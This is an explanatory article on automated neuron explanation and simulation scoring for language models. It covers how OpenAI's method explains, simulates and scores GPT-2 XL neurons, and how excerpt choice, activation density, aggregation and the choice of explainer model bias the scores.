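# Automated explanation and simulation scores as a measure of how interpretable a language model's neurons are

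## How a neuron is explained, simulated and scored

Automated explanation is a technique in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. One language model reads text that makes a neuron, a small component of another language model, respond, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A further model, given only this description of the neuron, predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to new text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

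The method uses three models. The subject model is the one under study, in this case GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The explainer writes the description and the simulator makes the predictions. OpenAI used GPT-4 for both. Since 2023 other researchers have averaged simulation scores over many components to compare how interpretable different layers, models or designs are. How well such an average supports these comparisons depends on what goes into each score.

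### Neurons, activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. A neuron, in the sense used here, is one hidden unit of the feed-forward part. It multiplies the incoming numbers *x* by its own weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and passes the sum through an activation function φ:

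*a* = φ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation on a given token. A model's designers choose the activation function before training. GPT-2 uses GELU, which leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and pushes large negative sums to nearly zero. Many neurons therefore stay close to zero on most tokens and "fire", or take a clearly positive value, on a few. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each, or 307,200 in all.

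A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as units of weight and the names of courts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found most neurons are polysemantic. A one-line description of such a neuron either covers one of its meanings and misses the others, or is so vague that it covers nearly everything. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses this problem with a set of cooperating language-model agents. One agent breaks a compound description into single conditions that a test could refute, and another groups those conditions into clusters, each standing for one meaning of the neuron.

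Another approach is to explain the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns activations into dictionary entries, its decoder turns the entries back into activations, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 entries were active at a time, while the dictionary for a single layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B could hold 131,000. Each entry is called a feature. Like a neuron, a feature has one activation per token, so researchers can explain and score it with the same procedure, and much of the evidence about automatic scores since 2024 concerns features. Results about features may not hold for neurons, because autoencoders are designed to produce units that are easier to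 describe.

### From excerpts to an explanation

The procedure starts with a search for text that makes the neuron fire. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of GPT-2 XL's training data, about 3.8 million tokens, through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on each token. For each neuron, OpenAI then gave the explainer the five excerpts containing that neuron's highest single activations. Course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, instead give 50,000 excerpts, with the top 20 used for the explanation. Lee and colleagues ran OpenAI's released code as the baseline for their own experiments, which is a reason to trust their account of the prompt over the notes.

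According to Atkinson and Feucht, the OpenAI team tried explaining neurons from the excerpts that activated them most strongly and from a random selection, and found that the strongest excerpts produced better explanations. This makes sense for a neuron that is silent on most text, because a random selection might contain no example of it firing.

Suppose a neuron fires on units of weight. Its five strongest excerpts include "Add 20 grams of salt", "a parcel of 3 pounds" and "two ounces of butter", and its highest activation is 6.0, on "grams". Raw activations are awkward for a language model to read, so the procedure rescales them to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with the neuron's maximum in these excerpts set to 10. An activation of 6.0 becomes 10, 3.0 becomes 5 and 0.6 becomes 1. Negative values, which GELU can produce in small amounts, become 0. Rescaling discards the original size of the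 activations, so a neuron that never exceeds 0.5 looks the same to the explainer as one that reaches 6.

The explainer's prompt consists of instructions, a few worked examples from other neurons, and then the excerpts. The excerpts are written with one token per line, followed by a tab and its rescaled activation. Lee and colleagues calculated that this layout takes four times as many tokens as the text alone. Their average prompt was 2,338 tokens long, more than half the context window of most of the models they used. The explainer responds with a short phrase, which for the invented neuron is "units of measurement that follow a number".

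That phrase is too broad, since the neuron fires on weights but not on minutes or miles. The explainer couldn't have known this, because all five excerpts showed the neuron firing and none included a unit of time on which it didn't fire. This example is invented, but the problem also occurred in practice. The contributions statement by Bills and colleagues credits team member Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

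### From an explanation to predicted activations

The simulator receives the explanation "units of measurement that follow a number" and an excerpt that the explainer has not seen, but none of this neuron's real activation values. Its prompt begins with a short description of the task, including a note that most activations will be 0. Examples of other neurons follow, with their explanations and activations. The prompt ends with the new explanation and the new excerpt, which is again written one token to a line, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation.

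OpenAI's procedure gets a prediction for every token in an excerpt from a single pass through the simulator, which is faster than having the simulator write out a number for each token. The excerpt goes in as a finished piece of text, and the simulator generates nothing. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text, the procedure can look up the 15 tokens to which the simulator gave the highest probability at each position occupied by "unknown". It keeps only those that are whole numbers from 0 to 10, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by these probabilities. A slower variant uses a separate prompt for each token.

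Suppose the new excerpt is "Bake the 400 gram loaf for 30 minutes". At the position after "gram", the simulator gives a probability of 0.45 to 8, 0.27 to 10 and 0.18 to 5. The remaining 0.10 is on tokens that are not numbers, so it is excluded, and dividing by 0.90 rescales the three probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.0. The explanation leaves unclear whether units of time count, so at the position after "minutes" the simulator splits its probability on number tokens evenly between 0 and 10. The expected value is 5, which reflects this uncertainty, whereas writing a single number would force a choice.

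| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| Bake | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 |
| gram | 6 | 8 |
| loaf | 1 | 1 |
| for | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |
| minutes | 0 | 5 |

The last step compares the two columns using the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when both columns rise and fall together. The correlation ignores units, so the simulated values can stay on their scale of 0 to 10 while the real ones keep their original scale. Here the correlation is 0.80. It would have been 0.99 if the simulator had treated minutes as irrelevant and predicted 0 for that token. An explanation that is wrong about time can still score 0.80 on this excerpt because it is right about the one token on which the neuron activates strongly.

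Scoring uses several excerpts for each neuron and computes one correlation over all their tokens together, rather than averaging a separate correlation for each excerpt. If the simulator predicts the same value for every token, the correlation is undefined and the neuron gets no score.

Because simulation relies on token probabilities, Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as their simulator. OpenAI's interface did not return GPT-4's token probabilities, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a less capable model. OpenAI also devised an ablation score, which puts the simulated activations into the running subject model and measures the change in its output, but the team found that this took a lot of compute and mostly used the correlation instead.

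### Random-only and top-and-random scoring

The score also depends on the choice of excerpts. Random-only scoring draws them at random from the corpus, so it measures how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activations on typical text. Top-and-random scoring mixes random excerpts with some of those that activate the neuron most strongly.

Random-only scoring works poorly for neurons that fire rarely. Suppose that the weight neuron fires strongly on one token in 2,000. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, and in about 85 per cent of such draws the neuron fires strongly on none of them. The score then depends on small variations around zero, which the explanation does not describe. A sample large enough to contain a fair number of strong activations would require far more simulation, which is the most computationally demanding step. Paulo and colleagues describe oversampling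 strong excerpts as a way to reduce the variance of the score with little computation, and acknowledge that it introduces a bias.

Atkinson and Feucht give a further reason. A polysemantic neuron has several unrelated meanings, so there may be no simple explanation of its behaviour on random text, however good the explainer is. The excerpts that activate it most strongly are more likely to share one meaning, so top-and-random scoring tests the method roughly as it would work if polysemanticity were already solved.

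Scoring on top-and-random excerpts changes what the score measures. A high score shows that the explanation separates the neuron's strongest activations from ordinary text, but not that it captures what the neuron does at middling levels, where its other meanings may lie. If the weight neuron also fired moderately on the names of courts, those names would rarely appear among its strongest excerpts or a handful of random ones, so an explanation that never mentions courts would score almost as well. Averages from the two kinds of excerpt set are therefore not directly comparable. Atkinson and Feucht note that the top-and-random scores for GPT-2 XL are the more encouraging of the two.

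### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, so scoring millions of units this way is slow and takes a lot of compute. Two less compute-intensive tests ask for yes-or-no judgements instead. In detection scoring, a language model reads the explanation and a few whole excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the unit. In fuzzing scoring, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that would activate a unit matching the explanation.

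For the weight neuron, a detection item might be "Add 20 grams of salt" (the right answer is yes) or "The train left at noon" (no). A fuzzing item could show the first sentence with "grams" marked, which is correct, or with "salt" marked, which is incorrect. Detection is the more forgiving test, since the model only has to recognise the right sort of passage, not the exact token. Paulo and colleagues note that an explanation that names the right tokens but omits the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so a gap between the two scores is informative.

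In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published its method for building test items for SAE features. For detection, the team ranked a feature's activations by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and took five excerpts from each, which makes 50 activating excerpts. They added 20 random excerpts on which the feature did not fire. For fuzzing, they took seven activating excerpts from each group and marked the correct tokens in five of them and randomly chosen wrong tokens in the other two. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates on items where the answer is yes and items where it is no. A model that guesses gets 0.5, so a detection score of 0.5 corresponds to a simulation score of about 0.

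EleutherAI found that simulating five excerpts took about 24,000 prompt tokens, while detection or fuzzing took fewer than 800. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, would have cost about $4,700 by simulation and $125 by either detection or fuzzing. It is less clear whether the cheaper tests measure the same thing as simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with the simulation score at 0.61, so the tests have something in common but rank many features quite differently. After looking through individual features, the team also reported that the scoring model was very bad at recognising wrongly marked excerpts in the fuzzing test, even though the marks were on random tokens. They suspected that the task was too hard for the model. If so, a low fuzzing score can reflect the scoring model's limits as much as a poor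 explanation.

### Scores for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI explained and scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and released the results. It reported that over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, the explanations account for most of the neurons' top-activating behaviour. This wording suggests top-and-random scoring, although OpenAI's announcement does not name the set. OpenAI said that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". It also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand.

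Atkinson and Feucht report a mean score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. They compare it with a top-and-random result, so they presumably used the same scoring. Lee and colleagues sampled the whole network, drawing ten neurons at random from each of the 48 layers. They had GPT-4 explain these neurons with OpenAI's original prompt and obtained a mean of 0.121. Their mean may be lower partly because they used a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and partly because scores fall in later layers. A mean of roughly 0.12 to 0.15 is a fair summary, and it is low. The excerpt about the 400 gram loaf scored 0.80 with an explanation that was plainly wrong about minutes.

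In August 2023 OpenAI disclosed in a README file, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that it had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU instead of the original, so the activations behind the released explanations were slightly off. For GPT-2 Small, a smaller model in the same family, the median error was 0.009, and only one value in a thousand had an error above 0.17. Errors of that size would hardly affect a neuron whose activation peaks at 6, but they could matter for neurons whose activations are all small.

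### From one neuron to a whole model

Before 2023, researchers usually worked out what a neuron did by reading the excerpts that activated it most strongly. At five minutes per neuron, this would take 25,600 hours for GPT-2 XL alone, or nearly thirteen years of full-time work, and GPT-2 XL is small compared with its successors. OpenAI said it automated this work because inspection by hand does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. It added that an automatic method should improve as the models that write the explanations improve, without further human effort.

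The score also seemed to remove another weakness of hand inspection. Researchers who looked at different neurons in different models had no common unit for comparing their impressions. A simulation score is a single number computed the same way for every neuron, so it can be averaged. A model-level score combines the scores of many units in a layer or model, either as their mean or as the share above a threshold such as 0.8. OpenAI immediately used scores this way to measure how well its technique worked in different parts of the network, and it reported that training models with different activation functions improved the scores. That last comparison uses the score to measure the subject model's design, whereas before it had measured the quality of an explanation.

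*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* calls simulation a popular evaluation method for language models and extends it to image models, using SigLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, as the simulator. The website Neuronpedia still offers an adapted version of OpenAI's prompt, and its *oai_token-act-pair* page lists explanations that newer models have written with it. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the aggregate scores of an autoencoder's features can show that the autoencoder as a whole is poor.

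All of these uses treat a low average score as a fact about the thing under study. Lee and colleagues point out that a neuron can score poorly either because it has no simple function to describe or because the method fails to find the function it has. An average combines both cases, and it also depends on every choice in the method, from the excerpts to the simulator. For example, in July 2023, within two months of publication, OpenAI released a further set of explanations for GPT-2 Small, produced with a slightly different methodology, and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL.

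## What the correlation score rewards

A neuron's simulation score depends on how often the neuron fires and which excerpts are used for scoring, regardless of how good the explanation is. Both effects follow from the formula for the correlation.

### The formula and what it leaves out

Number all the tokens in all the scoring excerpts in one run. Write *aᵢ* for the neuron's real activation on token *i* and *sᵢ* for the simulated one, with *ā* and *s̄* for their averages over every token. The simulation score is

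*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[ Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² ]

The numerator is large when the real and simulated activations rise above their averages on the same tokens. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Because the formula multiplies and squares deviations from the average, a few large activations dominate the result. In the excerpt about the 400 gram loaf, the real activations average 1 and their squared deviations add up to 30, and the token "gram" contributes 25 of that.

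Multiplying every simulated activation by a positive number α and adding a constant β changes the average *s̄* in the same way, so β drops out of every deviation and each deviation becomes α times as large. The factor α then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the simulator's scale of 0 to 10 need not match the scale of the real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, adds that OpenAI's calibration step, which fits the simulated values to the real ones, leaves the score unchanged as long as the fitted slope is positive. The invariance covers only linear changes. If the real activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the simulated ones are their squares, 0, 1 and 4, the order is the same but the correlation is 0.96.

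The score therefore does not measure how strongly a neuron fires in absolute terms. OpenAI's ablation score does depend on that, because it puts the simulated activations into the running model. Atkinson and Feucht give it as 1 − *D*ₛ/*D*ₘ, where *D*ₛ is the average change in the subject model's output when simulated activations replace the real ones, and *D*ₘ is the change when the neuron's mean activation replaces them. A score of 1 means that the output did not change, and 0 means that the explanation did no better than a constant. According to their notes, OpenAI found the correlation a reasonable proxy for this test, which takes more compute.

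### Rare firing and over-broad explanations

Activation density is the share of tokens on which a neuron fires. Its effect on the score is easiest to work out for a neuron that is either on (1) or off (0). Suppose the simulator predicts 1 wherever the explanation fits and 0 elsewhere. Let *d* be the neuron's density and *q* the share of tokens on which the simulator predicts firing. The explanation's precision, *p*, is the share of predicted firings that are real, and its recall is the share of real firings that are predicted.

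Take an explanation with perfect recall. Neuron and prediction are then both on for a share *d* of the tokens, so their covariance is *d* − *dq*, or *d*(1 − *q*). The variances are *d*(1 − *d*) and *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives √[*d*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *d*)], and since *d*/*q* is the precision,

*r* = √[ *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *d*) ]

When both rates are small, this is close to √*p*. If an explanation produces no false alarms but misses some firings, the same steps give roughly the square root of recall. In general, the score of a rarely firing neuron is about √(precision × recall), so on random text the formula treats false alarms and missed firings alike.

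Bills and colleagues also credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. As an invented example, suppose such a neuron fires on "stop" after "don't", once in 10,000 tokens, while "stop" appears 20 times in 10,000 tokens. If the explainer describes the neuron as responding to "the word stop", then *d* is 0.0001, *q* is 0.002 and *p* is 0.05. The explanation is wrong 19 times out of 20, and its score on random text is low, at about 0.22.

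The same explanation scores about 0.91 on a top-and-random set of ten 64-token excerpts, or 640 tokens. Each of the five top excerpts contains one real firing, and the random excerpts contain one unrelated "stop", so precision rises to 5/6. Finding five real firings in ordinary text would take 50,000 tokens, which would also contain about 95 false alarms.

At 19 unrelated uses per 10,000 tokens, five random excerpts contain 0.6 of them on average, and in about 54 per cent of draws they contain none. If the top excerpts also contain none, the over-broad explanation scores a perfect 1.00 in those draws.

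An explanation can also be too narrow. Suppose the explainer had written "the word stop after 'please don't'". This explanation would cover three in five firings and produce no false positives.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Score on random text | Score on top-and-random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "please don't" (too narrow) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
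| "stop" (too broad) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

The precision and recall in the table were measured on random text. Changing the excerpts reverses the ranking of the two faulty explanations. A researcher choosing between them by top-and-random scores would pick the one that is wrong on 95 per cent of its predictions. The choice of excerpts matters beyond single neurons, because Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as a feedback signal for training explainers. Training on top-and-random scores would do little to teach an explainer to add the words "after 'don't'".

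EleutherAI called simulation scoring biased toward recall, using the similar example of an SAE feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The table suggests that the bias comes from the excerpts rather than the correlation, since the broad explanation does far worse than the narrow one on random text. EleutherAI expected the same bias in its own detection and fuzzing tests, because random text is a weak source of counterexamples for them too. It tried taking counterexamples from features similar to the one being tested, which would be more likely to include "stop" without "don't". The method did not fully account for similar features firing together, so the team put those results in an appendix.

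Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the same point on real neurons in image and language models. They started with labels marking which inputs contain a neuron's concept and damaged them in two ways. One test deleted half the labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The other added random labels until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give the damaged labels a lower score.

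With uniformly sampled inputs, the Pearson correlation fell for over 99 per cent of neurons in both tests. With a top-and-random set (25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones), it fell for 88 per cent of neurons when labels were missing but only 60 per cent when there were extra ones. Random extra labels only roughly imitate an over-broad description, but the results were essentially the same with real broader categories. The team also tested how consistently each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation on uniform samples scored highest of all the measures, at 0.88, while the top-and-random version scored 0.66.

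They think oversampling strong activations makes the correlation resemble recall. They think this also explains why, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), explanations with very high scores from OpenAI's method did much worse on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Rank correlation replaces each activation with its position in the order, which makes it less sensitive to large values. Two later studies of SAE features used it, but in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues it failed on both kinds of damage, even with uniform samples. Most inputs neither activate a neuron nor contain its concept, and these inputs largely determine the ranks.

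Uniform sampling would require far more simulation, though. For the "stop" neuron, 50,000 tokens is about 780 excerpts, compared with ten in the top-and-random set.

### Neurons that fire often and by degrees

Real activations also vary in strength. Suppose a neuron is off on most tokens, and that when it fires, its activations have a mean μ and a standard deviation of κμ. A prediction that is right about when the neuron fires, but gives the same value every time, has a correlation of

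*r* = √[ (1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* + κ²) ]

With κ = 0.5, perfect on-off predictions score 0.89 for a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000, 0.82 for one that fires on half of all tokens, and 0.53 for one that fires on 90 per cent. If a neuron is always on, the prediction is constant and the score is undefined. Paulo and colleagues argue that because SAE features fire rarely, an on-off prediction could capture most of their variance, so they treat an explanation as a classifier. This argument holds for units that fire rarely, but a good score for a dense neuron requires an explanation that specifies when it fires strongly and when only weakly, which a one-line description seldom does.

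Over-broad explanations are easier to detect in dense neurons. If a neuron fires on 20 per cent of tokens and its explanation predicts firing on 40 per cent, including every token where the neuron does fire, the score on random text is 0.61. Five random excerpts would contain about 64 false alarms, so the error would show up in a top-and-random set. Oikarinen and colleagues found, in simulations of ideal neurons, that when a concept was present in more than 10 per cent of inputs, every measure except recall was sensitive to the extra labels.

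A graded neuron's top excerpts have a different weakness, since they may reveal little about what the neuron usually does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording the change in the model's accuracy and loss. On average, the 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top 10 per cent for 31 per cent. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An explanation that mentioned only skiing would score well on the strongest images, so the paper computed its correlations over a whole held-out set of images. The shares may differ for language model neurons that are inactive on most tokens.

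### Getting the excerpt right and getting the token right

The correlation pools the tokens of all excerpts, which gives a simulator two ways to score. It can pick out the right tokens within an excerpt, or it can predict higher values throughout the excerpts in which the neuron is more active. Chen splits the score into these two parts:

*r* = *r*_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + *r*_b η η̂

The within-excerpt correlation *r*_w is the correlation between the real and simulated activations after subtracting each excerpt's mean from its values. The between-excerpt correlation *r*_b is the correlation between the real and simulated excerpt means, weighted by excerpt length. η² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. The overall correlation splits exactly into within-excerpt and between-excerpt parts because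 deviations from an excerpt's mean sum to zero, so their products with any value that is constant across the excerpt also sum to zero.

Two excerpts of four tokens are enough to show how it works. The neuron is again the one for units of weight.

| Excerpt | Token | Real activation | Prediction from "weights in recipes" | Prediction from "recipes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
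| 1 | grams | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | flour | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | train | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | early | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations have an overall mean of 1 and squared deviations that add up to 32. The excerpt means are 2 and 0, and the difference between them accounts for 8 of the 32, so η² is 0.25 and η is 0.5. The predictions from "weights in recipes" have the same spread, so η̂ is also 0.5. They correlate with the real activations at 0.83 within excerpts, and the excerpt means correlate at 1. The score is 0.83 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25, or about 0.88, of which 0.25 comes from matching the excerpt means.

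The explanation "recipes" gives every token in the first excerpt the same value. Its predictions don't vary within excerpts, so η̂ is 1, the first term vanishes and the score is 0.5, even though the explanation doesn't mention weights. Any predictions that are constant within each excerpt score *r*_b η, which is at most η. Predicting each excerpt's true mean activation reaches this maximum.

A simulator can also make up for errors about tokens by raising its predictions for a whole excerpt. If it predicted 6, 2, 0 and 0 for the recipe excerpt, with the peak on "Add" instead of "grams", the score would be −0.25. Adding 10 to all four values raises the score to 0.32. As the added amount grows, the score approaches that of the excerpt-level prediction alone, which is at most η.

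This ceiling depends on how densely the neuron fires in its top excerpts. For an on-off neuron that fires on a share *f* of the tokens in its top excerpts and never in the random ones, with equal numbers of top and random excerpts, η is √[*f*/(2 − *f*)]. The "stop" neuron fires on one token in 64, so its ceiling is only 0.09, and a score of 0.91 requires the right tokens. The ceiling is 0.38 for a neuron that fires on a quarter of the tokens and 1 for one that fires on all of them. In this last case, an explanation that names only the topic deserves its high score, because the neuron responds to the topic as a whole. The ceiling is harder to interpret for neurons in between, where a middling score could come from rough knowledge of the topic or imperfect knowledge of the tokens. Chen puts the average ceiling at 0.288 for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, above the 0.160 that GPT-4's simulations scored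 on the same neurons. Chen recommends reporting the within-excerpt part beside the full score.

### From single scores to a model-level score

The two usual ways of combining scores, taking the mean and taking the share of neurons above a threshold, can give very different results. If every neuron in one layer scores 0.3, while in another layer a quarter score 0.9 and the rest 0.1, both layers have a mean of 0.3, but the share of neurons above 0.8 is zero in the first and 25 per cent in the second. In GPT-2 XL, the roughly 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8 contribute only about 0.003 to the mean over all 307,200, so doubling their number would hardly change a mean between 0.12 and 0.15. A small improvement to thousands of poorly explained neurons, by contrast, raises the mean but can leave the share above 0.8 unchanged.

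The meaning of a threshold also depends on the scoring set. On random text, an explanation that predicts every firing of a rare on-off neuron needs a precision of about 0.64 to score 0.8. On the 640-token set with five firings, the same explanation reaches 0.8 with up to two false alarms, no matter how many it would produce in ordinary text.

Neurons that never fire need their own scoring rule. If a neuron's real activation is exactly 0 on every scoring token, the denominator is 0 and the correlation is undefined. GELU rarely outputs exact zeros, so a silent neuron can still receive a score, though a meaningless one. The model-level score can depend heavily on whether silent neurons are left out or counted as 0. If 300 of 1,000 neurons are silent and the other 700 average 0.5, leaving the silent ones out gives 0.50 and counting them as 0 gives 0.35.

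Whether a unit counts as silent depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B with an SAE of 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15 per cent of the features never fired, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, 1 per cent never fired and 15 per cent fired no more than 200 times. In an SAE with 16,000 features, about 10 per cent fired fewer than 200 times on the original text, which suggests that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

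An average over features that fire at least 200 times would thus cover about 70 per cent of the larger dictionary on one corpus and 85 per cent on the other. If the first 70 per cent averaged 0.60 and the extra features 0.30 (invented scores), changing the corpus would lower the mean to 0.55 without altering any feature or explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports a small selection effect of this kind in its experiments on SAE features.

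Width causes a related problem when researchers compare models. If 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 feed-forward neurons scored above 0.8, the share would be 2.7 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for the same number in GPT-2 XL. The share measures how likely a randomly chosen neuron is to have a good explanation. It doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour people can explain, because a wider model could contain every well-explained neuron of a narrower one and still have a lower average score.

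Averages also give each unit the same weight, whether or not it matters to the model's output. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this for SAE features by simulating all of them from their explanations, decoding the result back into the subject model's activations and measuring how much worse the model then predicts text. The explanations come from Neuron to Graph, which describes a unit by patterns of tokens instead of a sentence. These explanations take little compute to simulate but can only capture simple patterns. The measure reflects both precision and recall, with more weight on recall for features that fire often. Unlike a correlation, it depends on the scale of the simulated activations, so the paper multiplies each simulated feature by a constant that fits it to the real activations.

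The earlier formulas also show how density alone can change a model-level score. Suppose all the explanations are equally good, in the sense that each catches all of its neuron's firings and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 of the tokens where the neuron is silent. For the top-and-random column, assume one firing in each of five top excerpts and the average number of firings and false alarms in the rest of the set.

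| Activation density | Precision on random text | Score on random text | Score on top-and-random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

If half of a model's neurons had a density of 0.01 and half a density of 0.001, its mean score on random text would be 0.83, and half of its neurons would score above 0.8. If a change to the model then made every neuron fire a tenth as often, the mean would fall to 0.50 and no neuron would score above 0.8, while the top-and-random scores would barely change.

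For neurons with graded activations, lower density can instead raise the score. If the simulator predicts only whether such a neuron fires, and κ is 0.5, the score rises from 0.53 to 0.89 as density falls from 0.9 to 0.01. Part of the gain that Bills and colleagues got from different activation functions could therefore come from a change in how often the neurons fired, even if the neurons' meanings became no simpler.

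## How the explainer and simulator change the score

A simulation score also depends on which language models write the explanation and predict the neuron's activations from it. Several teams have measured this by changing the explainer, its prompt or the simulator while keeping the subject model fixed. Because the neurons don't change, a shift in the average score reflects the method.

### Larger explainers and human writers

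In 2023 OpenAI found that the average score rose as the explainer became more capable. Atkinson and Feucht describe this rise as slow. OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations and reported that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4 explain random neurons of GPT-2 XL, using OpenAI's original prompt and the same simulator for both. The mean score rose by about a quarter, from 0.096 with GPT-3.5 to 0.121 with GPT-4. The standard errors were below 0.006, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although GPT-3.5 explained 20 neurons per layer and GPT-4 only ten.

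Paulo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. Their explainers were the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a person. The table gives median scores.

| Explainer | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
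| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Person | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

In simulation, the larger Llama scored 0.03 higher than the smaller one, and Claude scored only 0.01 higher than the larger Llama. The team had not tuned its prompts for Claude and thinks that tuning them might have helped. The human explainer did clearly better than every model in simulation but no better in fuzzing or detection, so whether people still write better explanations depends on the test. The human explained only 100 features, and the simulation scores also cover only 100.

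### Prompts, excerpts and revision

Lee and colleagues found OpenAI's layout of one token per line hard for a person to follow, so they wrote four alternatives that keep the excerpt as ordinary text. The simplest, Summary, prints the excerpt and then lists its most strongly activating tokens. Highlight puts square brackets around those tokens instead. The other two combine both layouts, and one also adds the activation values.

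With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, Summary raised the mean for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, slightly more than switching to GPT-4 had. It also used less than half as many tokens, at 959 per neuron. With GPT-4, Summary scored 0.124 and OpenAI's original prompt scored 0.121, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 therefore depended on the prompt. It was 0.025 with OpenAI's prompt and 0.011 with Highlight, and it disappeared with Summary.

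Lee and colleagues also tested neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's released data. When GPT-4 wrote new explanations for a sample of these using OpenAI's prompt, the mean score was 0.228. The weaker simulator probably accounts for part of the drop, and OpenAI's released explanations had gone through extra refinement. Selection also contributes, because choosing neurons by a noisy score favours those that scored well by luck.

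In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce tested explainer prompts on the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Highlighted text again gave higher scores than pairs of tokens and activations. Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores. The team suspects that both changes made the explanations less varied, which matters for a method that generates several and keeps the best. Paulo and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made little difference for SAE features.

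The choice of excerpts in the explainer's prompt can affect the score more than the prompt's layout. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from a feature's strongest excerpts with explanations written from excerpts sampled evenly across its whole range of activations. Across more than 500 features the difference was small, with a median fuzzing score of 0.73 for the strongest excerpts and 0.77 for the even sample. For individual features the difference could be very large, and either set of excerpts could give the higher score.

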